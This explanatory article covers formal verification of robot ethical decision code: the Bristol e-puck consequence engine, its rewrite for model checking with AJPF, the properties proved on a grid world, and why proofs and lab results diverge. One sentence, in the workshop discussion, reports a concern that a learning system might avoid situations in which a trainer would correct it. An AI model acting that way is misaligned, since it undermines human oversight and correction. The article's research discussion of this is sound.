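# Formal verification of ethical decision-making code in robots, and why model checking and experiments can disagree

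## Background: ethical decision modules, model checking and three kinds of simulation

An ethical decision module is the part of a robot's software that compares possible actions against ethical rules and selects among them. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists and roboticists, many of them in Liverpool and Bristol, have tried to prove properties of such modules by formal verification, which uses logic and mathematics to establish whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Several of the proofs succeeded. But in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) modelled the ethical code of a small e-puck robot, and the probabilities they computed from the model with a tool named PRISM were very different from the frequencies in earlier laboratory runs. A robot's ethical code can therefore be proved to meet a requirement in a model while the robot's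 results differ from the model's predictions. What such a proof establishes depends on which part of the robot it covers and on what is used in place of everything else.

### Where the ethical module sits

Most robot controllers follow a three-layer pattern. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, illustrates it with a household errand. The top layer generates a goal, in this case retrieving the beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks the goal into tasks, such as moving to the fridge and opening the door. The bottom layer turns each task into motor actions, such as driving forward or raising an arm. None of these layers needs a rule about harm to bystanders.

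Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a further component for that purpose. He designed it for armed military robots and called it an ethical governor, after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe bounds. The governor checks actions proposed by the rest of the system against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and it suppresses, restricts or transforms any lethal action outside the permitted set. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the consequence engines of the 2010s, and more recent governors with learned components, back to this design. In an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, Arkin mentioned that his group had also developed a version for health care.

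A governor that only vets proposed actions cannot prevent harm that results from inaction. If a person is walking towards a hole and no layer of the controller proposes stepping in the way, the governor can veto bad actions but cannot help the person. Bremner and colleagues illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. One remedy, used in the e-puck robot, is to evaluate every available action, including those that serve no current goal. The robot's consequence engine simulated each action, predicted the outcome for everyone present and passed on the least harmful actions. Bremner and colleagues later let the ethical layer generate its own proposals when all of the controller's were unsatisfactory. They placed that layer between tasks and motor actions because their ethical rules applied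 to tasks, such as walking to a particular object.

### Why the rules should be explicit

Engineers can verify a separate ethical layer without verifying the rest of the controller, but this only helps if the layer's contents are in a form that someone can examine. Bremner and colleagues want the reasoning to be open to inspection so that people affected by a robot can see whether its rules match their own values and investigators can find the cause of an accident. They found it hard to extract explanations from utility functions, which reduce each option to a single number, and judged it virtually impossible to extract them from neural networks.

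A recent governor for a robot arm shows what is at stake for verification. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a language model to read a text description of a task and estimate the probability that the task is unsafe. Their governor combines that probability with two measures of the model's uncertainty into a risk score:

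R = 0.6 × (probability of unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − highest class probability) + 0.2 × (variance of the class probabilities)

If the score R reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. On held-out examples the classifier was right about 72–73% of the time, and it labelled 419 of 1,285 ethically sensitive descriptions (roughly a third) as acceptable. It would be easy to prove that the arm always moves to its safe pose when R reaches the threshold. The proof would be sound but nearly worthless, because everything of ethical interest happens when the score is computed. When explicit rules make the ethical decision instead, a proof can cover that decision.

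### Model checking

The proofs in this field mostly come from model checking, an automatic, exhaustive search of all possible executions of a model for a violation of a stated property. A tutorial by Fisher and Dennis, *Verifiable Autonomy*, introduces it with a program that has nothing to do with robots:

```
x = a random choice from 1, 2, 3, 4
while x is not 2:
    if x < 2 then x = x + 1
    if x > 2 then x = x - 1
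```

A state is a snapshot of everything the program stores at one moment, which here is little more than the value of x. An execution is a sequence of states that the program can pass through. This program has four executions. It can start at 2 and stop, or go from 1 to 2, from 3 to 2, or from 4 through 3 to 2. The property to check is that x has the value 2 at some moment. All four executions satisfy it, so the program has the property. Ordinary testing gives less assurance because it can miss executions. If the four starting values are equally likely, ten test runs will miss at least one of them about 22% of the time.

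Without its last line, the program never changes x when x starts at 3, so the loop runs forever. A model checker would report the execution 3, 3, 3 and so on as a counterexample, meaning an execution that violates the property. Programmers value counterexamples because they show the steps that lead to the failure.

Model checkers search for counterexamples. The tool negates the property, giving "x is never 2", and looks for an execution that satisfies the negation. If the search finishes without finding one, the original property holds. To check that something eventually happens, the tool must also detect when an execution returns to an earlier state, because a loop that avoids the value 2 can repeat forever, which allows a finite search to find an infinite counterexample.

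### "Always", "eventually" and "believes"

Temporal logic provides a notation for such properties. The operator □ means "always", at this and every later moment of the execution, and ◇ means "eventually", at this or some later moment. The property of the small program is ◇(x = 2). The two operators are often combined as □(p → ◇q), which means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later, with no deadline.

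Robots act on stored information about their surroundings, so verifiers add a belief operator. B(a, p) means that agent a believes p, which is to say that its program currently stores p as a belief, whether or not p is true. A related operator, P(p), means that p is perceptible in the agent's environment, even if the agent has not recorded it as a belief.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, give a working example. They added a small safety program to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites and proved this property of it:

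□(B(agent, too_close) → ◇B(agent, stopped))

The formula means that whenever the agent believes "too close", it believes "stopped" then or at some later moment. They started from a stricter requirement, that the robot stop immediately on detecting an obstacle within 5 cm. Their model checker cannot express explicit times, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually", which they acknowledge is an approximation. Because of the belief operators, the formula also covers only what the agent believes. If the laser scanner misses a barrel, the agent never believes "too close", and the formula stays true while the robot drives into the barrel. It also stays true if the program records a stop but the wheels keep turning.

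### BDI agents

Formulas about beliefs can be checked only on a program that has beliefs as identifiable parts. A BDI agent is such a program, because its choices are written as rules over explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, define beliefs as the agent's knowledge about itself and its environment, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is currently pursuing. In each cycle, the agent takes in new perceptions, updates its beliefs, picks a rule whose conditions hold and carries out the rule's instructions. The safety program in *Safe-ROS* has a single rule: when the belief "too close" appears, the agent sends the stop command and records that the robot has stopped.

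This way of programming limits what a proof can be about, as its advocates acknowledge. Fisher and Dennis verify what the system chooses to do given its beliefs, and leave its effect on the world to other methods. Bremner and colleagues say that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but one can show that it acts for the right reasons. That is perhaps the most natural guarantee to want for an ethical module, but it includes no information about how often a person ends up in the hole.

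### Checking a model or checking the program

Traditional model checking requires a model. Model extraction produces one from existing program code, either manually or automatically, and in both cases the proof applies to the robot only as far as the model matches the code. Program model checking avoids model extraction by running the actual code through all its possible executions.

*Model Checking Programs*, by Visser, Havelund and colleagues, uses a NASA case to argue for model checking program code directly. Analysts examined the Remote Agent, a spacecraft control system. The errors they found, such as a failure to protect code that two processes must not run at once, were programming mistakes and not design flaws. The same kind of mistake was later made in a neighbouring module, and it caused the software to lock up in flight, 60,000 miles from Earth. Checking only the design would probably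 have missed this error, because designs seldom include that level of detail.

The model checker Java PathFinder replaces the virtual machine that normally runs a Java program with one that records every choice made during a run, such as a random number or the order in which parallel processes take turns, then backtracks and tries the alternatives. An earlier version translated Java into the input language of another model checker, but the translation failed on features that language lacked, such as floating-point numbers. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends the tool to BDI agents and adds the belief operator. Luckcuck and colleagues stress that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and that it does so beforehand, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down.

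Fisher and Dennis report that checking with this tool takes minutes or hours, where conventional model checkers need seconds. The tool also accepts only programs that run on Java, while much robot software, including the e-puck's ethical code, is written in Python or C++. Checking such software still requires extracting a model from it.

Even when checking the real code, verifiers must supply a verification environment, which stands in for the world and the rest of the program and feeds inputs to the module. The environment can allow every input (unconstrained) or assume that some never occur (constrained). Benjumea and colleagues gave their agent ready-made beliefs instead of raw laser data.

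### State explosion

Exhaustive search takes a lot of computation. A module with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations at a single moment, and one with twenty has more than a million. Each further round of inputs multiplies the number again. Verification researchers call this growth state explosion. Parallel processes add to it because their steps can interleave in many orders. Visser and colleagues tested a toy program in which two independent processes each did little more than set a variable and create an object, and it produced 258 states. They cut the number to 38 by skipping equivalent states and orderings that could make no difference. Even with such techniques and better hardware, they expected to handle programs of up to about 10,000 lines.

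The exhaustive search used in model checking needs a finite number of positions, but a physical floor has infinitely many. Researchers therefore usually simplify their model of the world by using fewer inputs, coarser distances or a simpler map. Each simplification may change what the results mean for the robot.

### Three things called simulation

The literature on ethical robots uses "simulation" for three different things, and the e-puck case involves at least two of them.

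The simulator inside the robot predicts the outcomes of possible actions, so it is part of the machine under study, and bad predictions change how the robot behaves. The one in Winfield's consequence engine (Winfield, 2014) used the open-source program Stage. It ran twice a second and tried about 30 possible next actions each time, simulating about 70 cm of motion for each. Stage ran on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, but was logically part of the robot.

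The verifier, not the robot, uses the simplified world inside a verification model. Dennis and colleagues, for example, replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. A mistake in this simplified world does not change the robot's behaviour, but it distorts the conclusions people draw about that behaviour.

Simulation-based testing, finally, means running the control software in an artificial world and watching what happens. Benjumea and colleagues did this after their proof, in a simulated nuclear waste store. The safety agent stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the route planner. They also noted that stopping does not always make the robot safe, since it may stop beside a hazard. Checking the formula about "too close" and "stopped" could not have revealed that problem. In the laboratory they then moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. Tests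 like these cover only the situations that somebody runs, but they include the geometry and motion that the proof left out.

The e-puck disagreement is between probabilities computed by model checking a world of 25 squares and frequencies from runs with physical robots. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, used real e-pucks, some of them as proxy humans, robots that play the part of people. Winfield (2014), in a post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, counts 33 runs with two proxy humans and remarks that no two runs with physical robots are exactly identical. Every run also involved simulation, because the robot has an internal simulator as a component.

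## The robot experiment from which the first model was built

The laboratory frequencies in the e-puck disagreement come from an experiment by Winfield, Blum and Liu at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, published in 2014. Christian Blum, a visiting researcher from Berlin, programmed the robots and ran the trials. The team wanted to know whether a robot that simulates its own next actions could sometimes choose one that endangers itself to keep someone else from harm. Their paper first describes how the robot chooses as a short rule for an imaginary robot with four possible actions, then as a scoring method for the real robot's 30 or so actions.

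### The design on paper

The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. Each cycle starts from the current position and heading of every actor present. The engine simulates the candidate actions one by one and gives each actor's outcome a danger score. A layer that the team calls the safety/ethical logic determines how these scores affect the weight of each action. The engine passes the weighted actions to the part of the controller that selects the robot's next action only after it has simulated all of them.

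In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both approaching a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
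| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, the human falls |

A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still, and the person would fall. The ethical rule prevents this. In paraphrase:

```
if the human's danger is the same for every action:
    pass on the actions that are safe for the robot
otherwise:
    pass on the action(s) with the least danger to the human
```

Here the human's danger is 4 for one action and 10 for the other three, so the second branch applies and the robot moves ahead and to the right, into the human's path. The team noticed that this closely matches Asimov's first law, but did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

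The rule puts the human's safety strictly ahead of the robot's. If the human's scores differ at all between actions, the robot's own danger is ignored, so the robot would accept a 10 for itself to bring the human from 10 down to 4. If the human will fall whatever the robot does, the first branch applies and the robot protects itself. The rule leaves out the robot's errand and does not cover two people in danger at once.

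### The robots and the arena

The ethical robot, which the team named A after Asimov, was an e-puck with an added Linux board. A second e-puck, H, served as the proxy human. The arena measured 220 by 180 cm, and the hole was a 60 by 60 cm square that existed only as coordinates in software. An overhead Vicon motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on top of the robots. A received the tracked positions and the location of the hole as if from its own sensor. H received neither. It drove straight ahead and used infrared sensors to steer around nearby obstacles, so it would enter the hole unless something got in its way.

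A could divert H only by driving into its path and triggering H's obstacle avoidance, because it could not push or warn H. The collision scored 4 in the table was therefore a near miss in practice. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) describe a later experiment with the same equipment and compare such proxy humans to people absorbed in their smartphones. They also point out that the motion-capture system was so precise that the robots had almost no measurement noise, whereas a robot relying on a camera would find it hard to locate the others. The rescue rates below therefore apply to a robot with nearly perfect position data.

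Robot A considered only about 30 actions at each half-second refresh because computing time was limited. Its internal simulator, Stage, ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 s of motion per refresh, and the team chose to look 10 s ahead for each action. Blum and colleagues explain that a robot that simulates far enough into the future will find danger at the end of every action and end up paralysed.

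In 10 s, H covered 0.7 m and A at most 1 m. The paper lists a maximum speed of 1.0 m/s for the command to go straight, but that is ten times too fast for these distances. Blum and colleagues put the e-puck's top speed at about 0.1 m/s.

Each action was an instruction to head for a point on the floor. Covering the whole arena with points would have taken too long, so the team laid a 6 by 5 grid of points over a 1 m by 1 m area around the hole and the goal. Some points were inside the hole. At top speed A moved only about 5 cm between refreshes, so it usually had several chances to change its target before reaching it.

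A predicted that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed, and it used a fixed map of the arena. Real e-pucks do not drive perfectly straight. To measure the prediction error, Blum and colleagues recorded six robots for 489 s and compared their paths with simulated ones. The error, relative to the distance travelled, grew with the length of the prediction. They attributed most of it to a 3° misalignment of the motion-capture system rather than to the simulator. In the rescue experiment, A limited such errors by replacing its old predictions at every refresh with new ones based on the latest positions. Its predictions also improved as it got closer to H, because it had less far to predict.

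The later experiment also gives some idea of how well this kind of prediction works. A robot had to cross a corridor where five others were moving, and in 54 runs without the engine it spent 25% of the time within 22 cm of another robot. With the engine, it spent 2%. Blum and colleagues repeated the comparison in simulation, using the same simulator for the robot's world and its predictions, and the figure with the engine was 0.3%. The engine worked well on real robots, but not as well as in simulation, even with nearly perfect tracking.

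### From a rule to a score

Blum and colleagues could assign danger scores by hand for four actions, but they needed a formula for 30 points on a grid, so they used potential functions. A potential function assigns a number to every position on the floor, much as a map assigns heights, and the robot heads for the best available value. In the corridor experiment, the function was shaped like a trough sloping from the start to the goal. The slope drew the robot forward, and the sides kept it near the direct line. When the simulation showed that an action was dangerous, they subtracted a penalty far larger than any value of the function, which effectively ruled the action out.

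In the rescue experiment, one potential function drew A towards its goal. A second, stronger one applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and it favoured points that brought A closer to that robot. The team considered the second function dispensable in principle, but it made A react significantly faster. They added the two together, took the value of the sum at each grid point and then allowed for the predicted danger to each robot. Dennis and colleagues describe the result as a weighted sum of four terms. With w₁ to w₄ for the weights, it has this form:

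score = w₁ × (closeness to the goal) − w₂ × (danger to A) − w₃ × (danger to a proxy human) + w₄ × (closeness to a proxy human in danger)

A took the action with the highest score. The if-then rule in the paper is therefore not the code that ran on the robot.

This matters because under the rule, no benefit to the robot can make up for a worse outcome for the human, while in a sum a large enough benefit can, unless the weights are lopsided enough to prevent it. Suppose a robot adds the two danger scores in each row of the four-action table and picks the lowest total. It will go ahead right, for a total of 8, which is also what the rule requires. But if it counts its own danger double, ahead right comes to 12, while turning left and standing still remain at 10, so the robot will choose one of those and let the person fall.

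According to Dennis and colleagues, the team chose weights that reproduced the priorities of the rule. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, also treat the scores as a numerical substitute for logical reasoning about how severe an outcome is and whether it affects a human or a robot. This is probably what the designers intended, but the priorities then depend on the values of the weights, which the 2014 paper does not give. When Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in Java to verify it, they followed the published rule more closely than the weighted sum.

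### One proxy human, then two

In the first trial A was alone. The team placed its start and goal so that heading straight for the goal would have taken it into the hole. The engine penalised the actions that led there, and A went around the hole in every run.

The second trial added H. In the run the paper illustrates, A first headed for its goal as before. By 4 s it had predicted H's fall and changed course, at 5.6 s it intercepted H, and at 14.8 s it reached its goal. A rescued H in every run. The paper does not state the number of runs for either trial, so it is hard to tell how reliable the perfect scores are.

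Winfield writes in a blog post that the team added a third trial because, once they had begun writing the paper, they felt it needed more than a robot that simply worked. They added a second proxy human, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole, both pointing towards it, so that A would notice them at about the same time. They gave A no rule for choosing between the two, because they thought such a rule was a matter for ethicists, not engineers, and because they wanted the dilemma to be evenly balanced. As far as Winfield (2025) knows, nobody had tested an ethical robot in such a dilemma before.

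The blog post gives the exact counts for the 33 runs:

| Proxy humans rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A rescued at least one proxy human in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%), although with so few runs the underlying rate could be a good deal higher or lower. In total, it rescued 22 of 66 proxy humans, or a third. The team did not report how many of the 22 were H and how many were H2.

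In the 14 complete failures, A rescued neither proxy human, although it had enough time to rescue one. The videos showed that A started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost the time it needed to reach either. In the failed run that the paper illustrates, A had predicted danger for both by 5.7 s, was still undecided at 7.6 s, and was too late to rescue either by 10.5 s. It then turned around and went on to its goal.

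Winfield calls this behaviour dithering and attributes it to the half-second refresh. A scored all its options anew in every cycle, and none of the four terms favoured the rescue it had already begun. When two rescues are almost equally good, a small shift in the robots' positions can presumably put the other one ahead. Frequent refreshing had helped A in the second trial by keeping its predictions accurate as it closed in on H, but in the third trial it also allowed A to abandon a rescue halfway. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes the robot as "pathologically indecisive" and reports the same behaviour in a later version with humanoid NAO robots, where the ethical robot switched from one proxy human to the other in three of five trials.

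The successes were largely luck. Winfield, Blum and Liu had made the set-up symmetrical, and they attribute the rescues to noise that happened to break the symmetry. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted danger for one proxy human slightly before the other. By the next refresh, A had already set off towards the first. After A had turned that one away, the situation was much like the second trial, and A could go after the other if enough time remained. In three runs the first rescue was very quick, and small differences between the two paths gave A just enough time for the second.

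The 58% therefore depends not only on the ethical code but also on how precisely the team placed the three robots and how close together in time the robots started. If this explanation is right, more careful placement would have made A fail more often with the same code.

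## Rewriting the ethical code as a model that can be checked

The e-puck's consequence engine was a Python program, and AJPF runs only Java, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote it. The original score had combined ethics with the pursuit of the robot's goal, and they also wanted to separate the two so that engineers could attach the engine to different robots and verify it on its own.

The Verifiable Autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014) is a log of this work, drawn from Louise Dennis's daily notes and the messages she attached to each code change. She started on 24 September 2014, and six days later AJPF had checked a first version. She worked mainly from the published description of the robot, comparing it with Winfield's Python source as she went. She annotated the Python in more detail on 2 October, when the Java version was already running.

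Dennis and colleagues extracted the model by hand and did not prove that the Java program makes the same choices as the Python one.

The original engine was not a BDI agent, but the team chose AJPF because the engine was a component in a wider system with a reasonably clear description, and its decisions were simple enough to express as an agent's. They used AJPF's companion toolkit, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, to build a small language for consequence engines. A programmer using this language mainly supplies a precedence order, which lists the kinds of actor from most to least important, and a severity map, which gives each kind of outcome a number. The programmer does not write out the steps of a decision. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) lists the code among the programs that ship with AJPF.

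### Two rules and a filter

Two rules govern the engine. The rule "model applicable actions" takes every action open to the robot, calls a simulation of it and records what the simulation predicts for each actor, for example that the human falls into the hole. The rule "evaluate outcomes" then reduces the list of actions with a filter:

```
for each kind of actor, in order of precedence:
    for each remaining action, add up the severity of
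        that kind of actor's predicted outcomes
    keep only the action(s) with the lowest total
```

In symbols, let S(h, a) be the total severity for actor h if the robot takes action a. One pass of the filter over a set of actions A keeps

keep(h, A) = { a in A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every a′ in A }

When the human comes first and the robot second, the engine outputs keep(robot, keep(human, A)). The robot's total therefore matters only between actions that tie for the lowest total for the human. The filter never returns an empty list, because some action always has the lowest total.

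On the four-action table from the original experiment, it runs as follows.

| Pass | Ahead left | Ahead | Ahead right | Stand still | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Ahead right |
| Robot | – | – | 4 | – | Ahead right |

The human's pass keeps only one action, moving ahead and to the right, so the robot's pass has no effect. If that action could not save the human, all four human scores would be 10 and the first pass would keep every action. The robot's pass would then compare scores of 0, 10, 4 and 0, and keep the two actions that score 0, "ahead left" and "stand still". After both passes, a separate function picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal, so the goal has the lowest priority.

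The published if-then rule gives the same answer as the filter in both cases, but the two are not equivalent. Suppose the human falls if the robot stands still, and the robot has two ways of preventing the fall, one of which drops the robot into the hole. The if-then rule keeps both rescues, because it ignores the robot's danger whenever the human's scores differ. The filter also checks the robot's danger and discards the rescue that needlessly drops the robot into the hole. Most people would call this an improvement, but it means that translating the code changed the robot's ethics.

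### How a rewrite can change the ethics

There is a larger difference between the filter and the weighted sum that ran on the e-puck. The four-action table doesn't show it, because both methods pick "ahead right" when the sum's weights are equal, but they choose differently between two invented actions.

| Action | Human harm | Robot harm | Equal sum | Sum with human harm doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
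| X | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Under X, the robot bumps into the human and then falls into the hole. Under Y, the human falls and the robot is unharmed. The filter picks X because it counts only harm to the human, which is 4 under X and 10 under Y. A robot that minimises the equally weighted sum of human and robot harm picks Y. Doubling the weight of human harm makes this robot pick X.

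Doubling the weight on human harm is not always enough. Suppose one action has human harm 0 and robot harm 10, and a second has human harm 4 and robot harm 0. The filter picks the first. With human harm doubled, the sums are 10 and 8, so the robot would pick the second and bump into someone to save itself. If each actor can score only 0, 4 or 10, the human weight must exceed 2.5 for the sum to always give the same choice as the filter, because the smallest nonzero difference in human harm (4) times the weight must exceed the largest difference in robot harm (10). Every further term in the sum, such as closeness to the goal, raises the required weight.

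Dennis and colleagues reply that a sum with suitable weights behaves like the filter, and that the original implementation used such weights. The arithmetic above supports the general point, but confirming it for the e-puck would require the actual weights.

The development log contains smaller changes of the same kind. On 30 September, Dennis recorded a bug fix that made the engine go through the whole list of actors, reasoning that it should look for the best action for all of them even if some have priority. On 1 October, she changed the engine to judge an action by the sum of the outcomes for all humans instead of the worst outcome for any one of them. Previously, if one person would fall if the robot took one action and two would fall if it took another, both actions scored 10, so nothing in the human's pass favoured saving somebody. With the sum, the scores became 10 and 20, and the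 robot would save the person it could. When she recomputed the probabilities for her model after the change, one human's chance of falling had dropped from 12.5% to zero.

Dennis and colleagues say they use the sum to minimise the number of people harmed, but it minimises total severity. With scores of 4 and 10, the engine would choose to bump into two people (8) rather than let one fall (10), which seems right, but it would let one person fall (10) rather than bump into three (12), which seems wrong. Nobody would notice this in a scenario with two humans. A single line of code determines whether the engine uses "worst" or "sum", and a programmer could easily mistake that choice for a technical detail.

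Researchers also disagreed about whether to use a filter or a sum. Dennis presented the work at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, and her report appears in the Verifiable Autonomy project's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015). Many participants preferred a system that calculates a single utility function and takes the option with the highest value. Such systems work well with learning algorithms, which can adjust the function from examples. Several people questioned whether a separate ethical layer could cope with more complex situations, in which ethical considerations are hard to separate from the robot's other goals. Dennis acknowledged the advantages of a single function but pointed out a problem that others at the workshop were studying. During training, such a system might learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would force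 it to choose options it scores lower.

A single function also makes verification harder because it mixes ethical reasoning with everything else. A verifier can state in one sentence what the filter should do, but has to account for the range of every term, including those unrelated to ethics, to state what a weighted sum should do.

### A laboratory of 25 squares

The engine needs surroundings to make predictions about, and AJPF can check an agent together with its surroundings only if both are Java programs with a finite number of states. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid. The hole occupied the central square. The robot and two humans, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side, with the hole between the robot and its goal.

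At each time step the robot could move to any square on the grid, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. To predict the result of a move, the program found every square touched by a straight line from the robot's position to its destination. If the hole was among them, the program predicted that the robot would fall. If a human stood on one of them, it predicted a collision for both the robot and the human. It also predicted that any human on a square next to the hole would fall. A collision stopped a human's advance, as obstacle avoidance had stopped the proxy humans in the laboratory.

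This verification environment is constrained by assumptions about the map, the robot's speed and the humans' habits. AJPF explored every sequence of human moves that those assumptions allow and proved that the robot always reaches its goal.

Model checking could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because in the modelled world humans sometimes do. In the paper's illustrated example, H2 stands next to the hole, on the far side from the robot. The straight line from the robot to H2 runs through the hole, so the robot would fall in before reaching H2.

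The team therefore looked for a property that would separate a bad choice from a hopeless position. They changed the grid program so that it told the robot whenever a human was in danger and whenever a safe path to a human existed. This information had no effect on what the robot did. It only gave AJPF something to refer to. With r for the robot, they then proved:

□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

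Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the robot ever believes that H1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to H1, from that moment on it never believes that H1 is in the hole. The grid program supplies these beliefs directly, so a faulty sensor cannot make them wrong.

The paper prints the formula with the first bracket closed after "path_to(h1)", so the opening □ covers only the condition. Read literally, the printed version constrains the robot only if H1 is in danger at every moment. H1 is not in danger at the start, so even a robot that ignored people would satisfy it. The paper's explanation in words fits the stronger version given here, which is presumably what the team meant.

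Dennis and colleagues proved the same property for H2, which surprised them. If both humans step towards the hole at once, the robot can reach only one of them, so the property should fail for the other. It held because of where the robot moved first. The humans have to make at least one move before the engine can detect any danger, and the robot uses that time to head for its goal. Its first move always took it to the same far corner, the closest safe square to the goal. From there, the hole lay between the robot and H2 whenever both humans had moved together, so the robot had no safe path to H2 and the property did not require it to act. Dennis and colleagues point out that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally distant squares.

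The proof is correct, but it covers less than it seems to. In the third laboratory trial, robot A had time to reach either proxy human and often reached neither. That situation never arises in the grid, so the proof cannot show how the engine would handle it. In the same report on the workshop, Dennis writes that the research had not yet reached the stage of considering ethical dilemmas.

The paper states a general limit of the engine, which predicts the outcome of a single action and cannot work out that the action will leave it with only bad options afterwards. The corner is also an example of this. Moving there harms nobody, so it passes the filter, but it puts the hole between the robot and a person who may need help one step later. Dennis noticed this on the day she first got the grid working and wrote in the log that it might be an idea to adapt the scenario to avoid it, but the published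 version kept it.

### Checking the engine alone

A proof about the grid depends on every assumption in the grid. To avoid this dependence, the team also checked the engine in a nearly unconstrained environment that didn't represent any particular world.

Dennis's manual explains that BDI programs usually contain no randomness, so a single agent's executions differ mainly because its inputs differ. If the Java environment picks those inputs at random, AJPF's search covers every possible choice.

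The consequence engine's inputs are predictions. The team gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, with no geometry. For each action, the environment returned a random subset of four possible outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions, and AJPF explored all of them. Some are physically odd, such as a collision that involves the human but nothing else. Including them does no harm, because a property that holds for every combination also holds for the realistic ones.

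AJPF's property language can refer to an agent's beliefs, but the engine had none. The team extended it to store the predicted outcomes and the selected actions as beliefs, with no other purpose than to make them visible to the checker. With ce for the consequence engine, they could then prove properties such as this one:

□((B(ce, sel(a₁)) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a₁, human(hole)))) → the engine also believes outcome(a, human(hole)) for a = a₂, a₃ and a₄)

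If the engine selects a₁ even though it predicts that the human will fall under that action, then it also predicts a fall under the other three actions.

A companion property covers the robot. If the engine selects a₁ and predicts that the robot will fall, then every other action would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision. The engine therefore lets the robot fall only when every alternative would also lose the robot or harm a human. The team proved similar properties for the remaining outcomes and concluded that the engine follows the intended order of priorities.

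These properties are not trivially true, because a plausible alternative design violates them. Suppose a programmer had used an equally weighted sum with the scores 4 and 10. In one of the 65,536 combinations, a₁ puts the human in the hole, and each of the other three actions involves a human collision and a fall for the robot. The sum is 10 for a₁ and 14 for each of the others, so the engine would select a₁. AJPF would report this as a counterexample to the property about avoidable falls, even if nobody had thought of the case beforehand. It is the same choice as the one between X and Y.

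According to the log, AJPF took almost two hours to check one of the properties, a long time for such a small program. Each extra action multiplies the number of combinations by 16, so five actions would give more than a million, and the 30 or so that the e-puck considered would give about 10³⁶. The proof covers exactly four actions. The filter would probably treat a fifth like the others, since the code compares them all in the same way, but AJPF did not check this. The environment also returned at most one fall and one collision for the human, so it never exercised the addition across several people that Dennis had introduced on 1 October.

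The freedom from assumptions has another drawback, which Dennis's manual illustrates with a program for a car's cruise control. In an environment that generates perceptions at random, the property "if the car accelerates, it will eventually be at the speed limit" is false, because nothing connects accelerating to the speed that the program perceives next. For the consequence engine, this means that the properties hold whether or not the predictions are accurate. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person is safe, the engine can let that person fall and still satisfy every property.

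The team described the result cautiously. When a workshop accepted the paper, a notice from the University of Liverpool (2014) called the work preliminary and the scenario used to prove correct selection very abstract. The paper lists several limits. It says that a system built around such an engine can perform only as well as the simulator that supplies the predictions, and that the language for stating priorities is too simple for many situations.

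Dennis and colleagues suggest that it may be acceptable for a robot to come "too close" to a person if that prevents the robot's own destruction. A programmer cannot express this exception in the filter, because its precedence order over actors always puts the human first. A weighted sum can express it easily, which is perhaps the best argument for the approach the workshop audience preferred.

The severity map is also the same in all circumstances, so the language cannot make an outcome worse in one context than in another. Yet for a robot in someone's home, the right balance between the person's privacy and a duty to report a problem can depend on the situation. Finally, the engine cannot derive priorities from more basic principles, so someone has to set them in advance. If a programmer put the robot ahead of the human in the precedence order and reversed the properties to match, AJPF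 would prove those properties too.

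## From program states to probabilities in PRISM

AJPF could not prove that the humans in the grid world never fall into the hole, because in some executions one of them does. The result would have been the same whether a fall occurred in one execution out of a thousand or in nearly all of them. To find out how likely a fall was, Dennis and colleagues used probabilistic model checking, which takes a model whose steps have probabilities and computes the probability that a property holds. Their tool was PRISM, a widely used model checker that researchers, mainly in Birmingham and Oxford, have developed since 1999.

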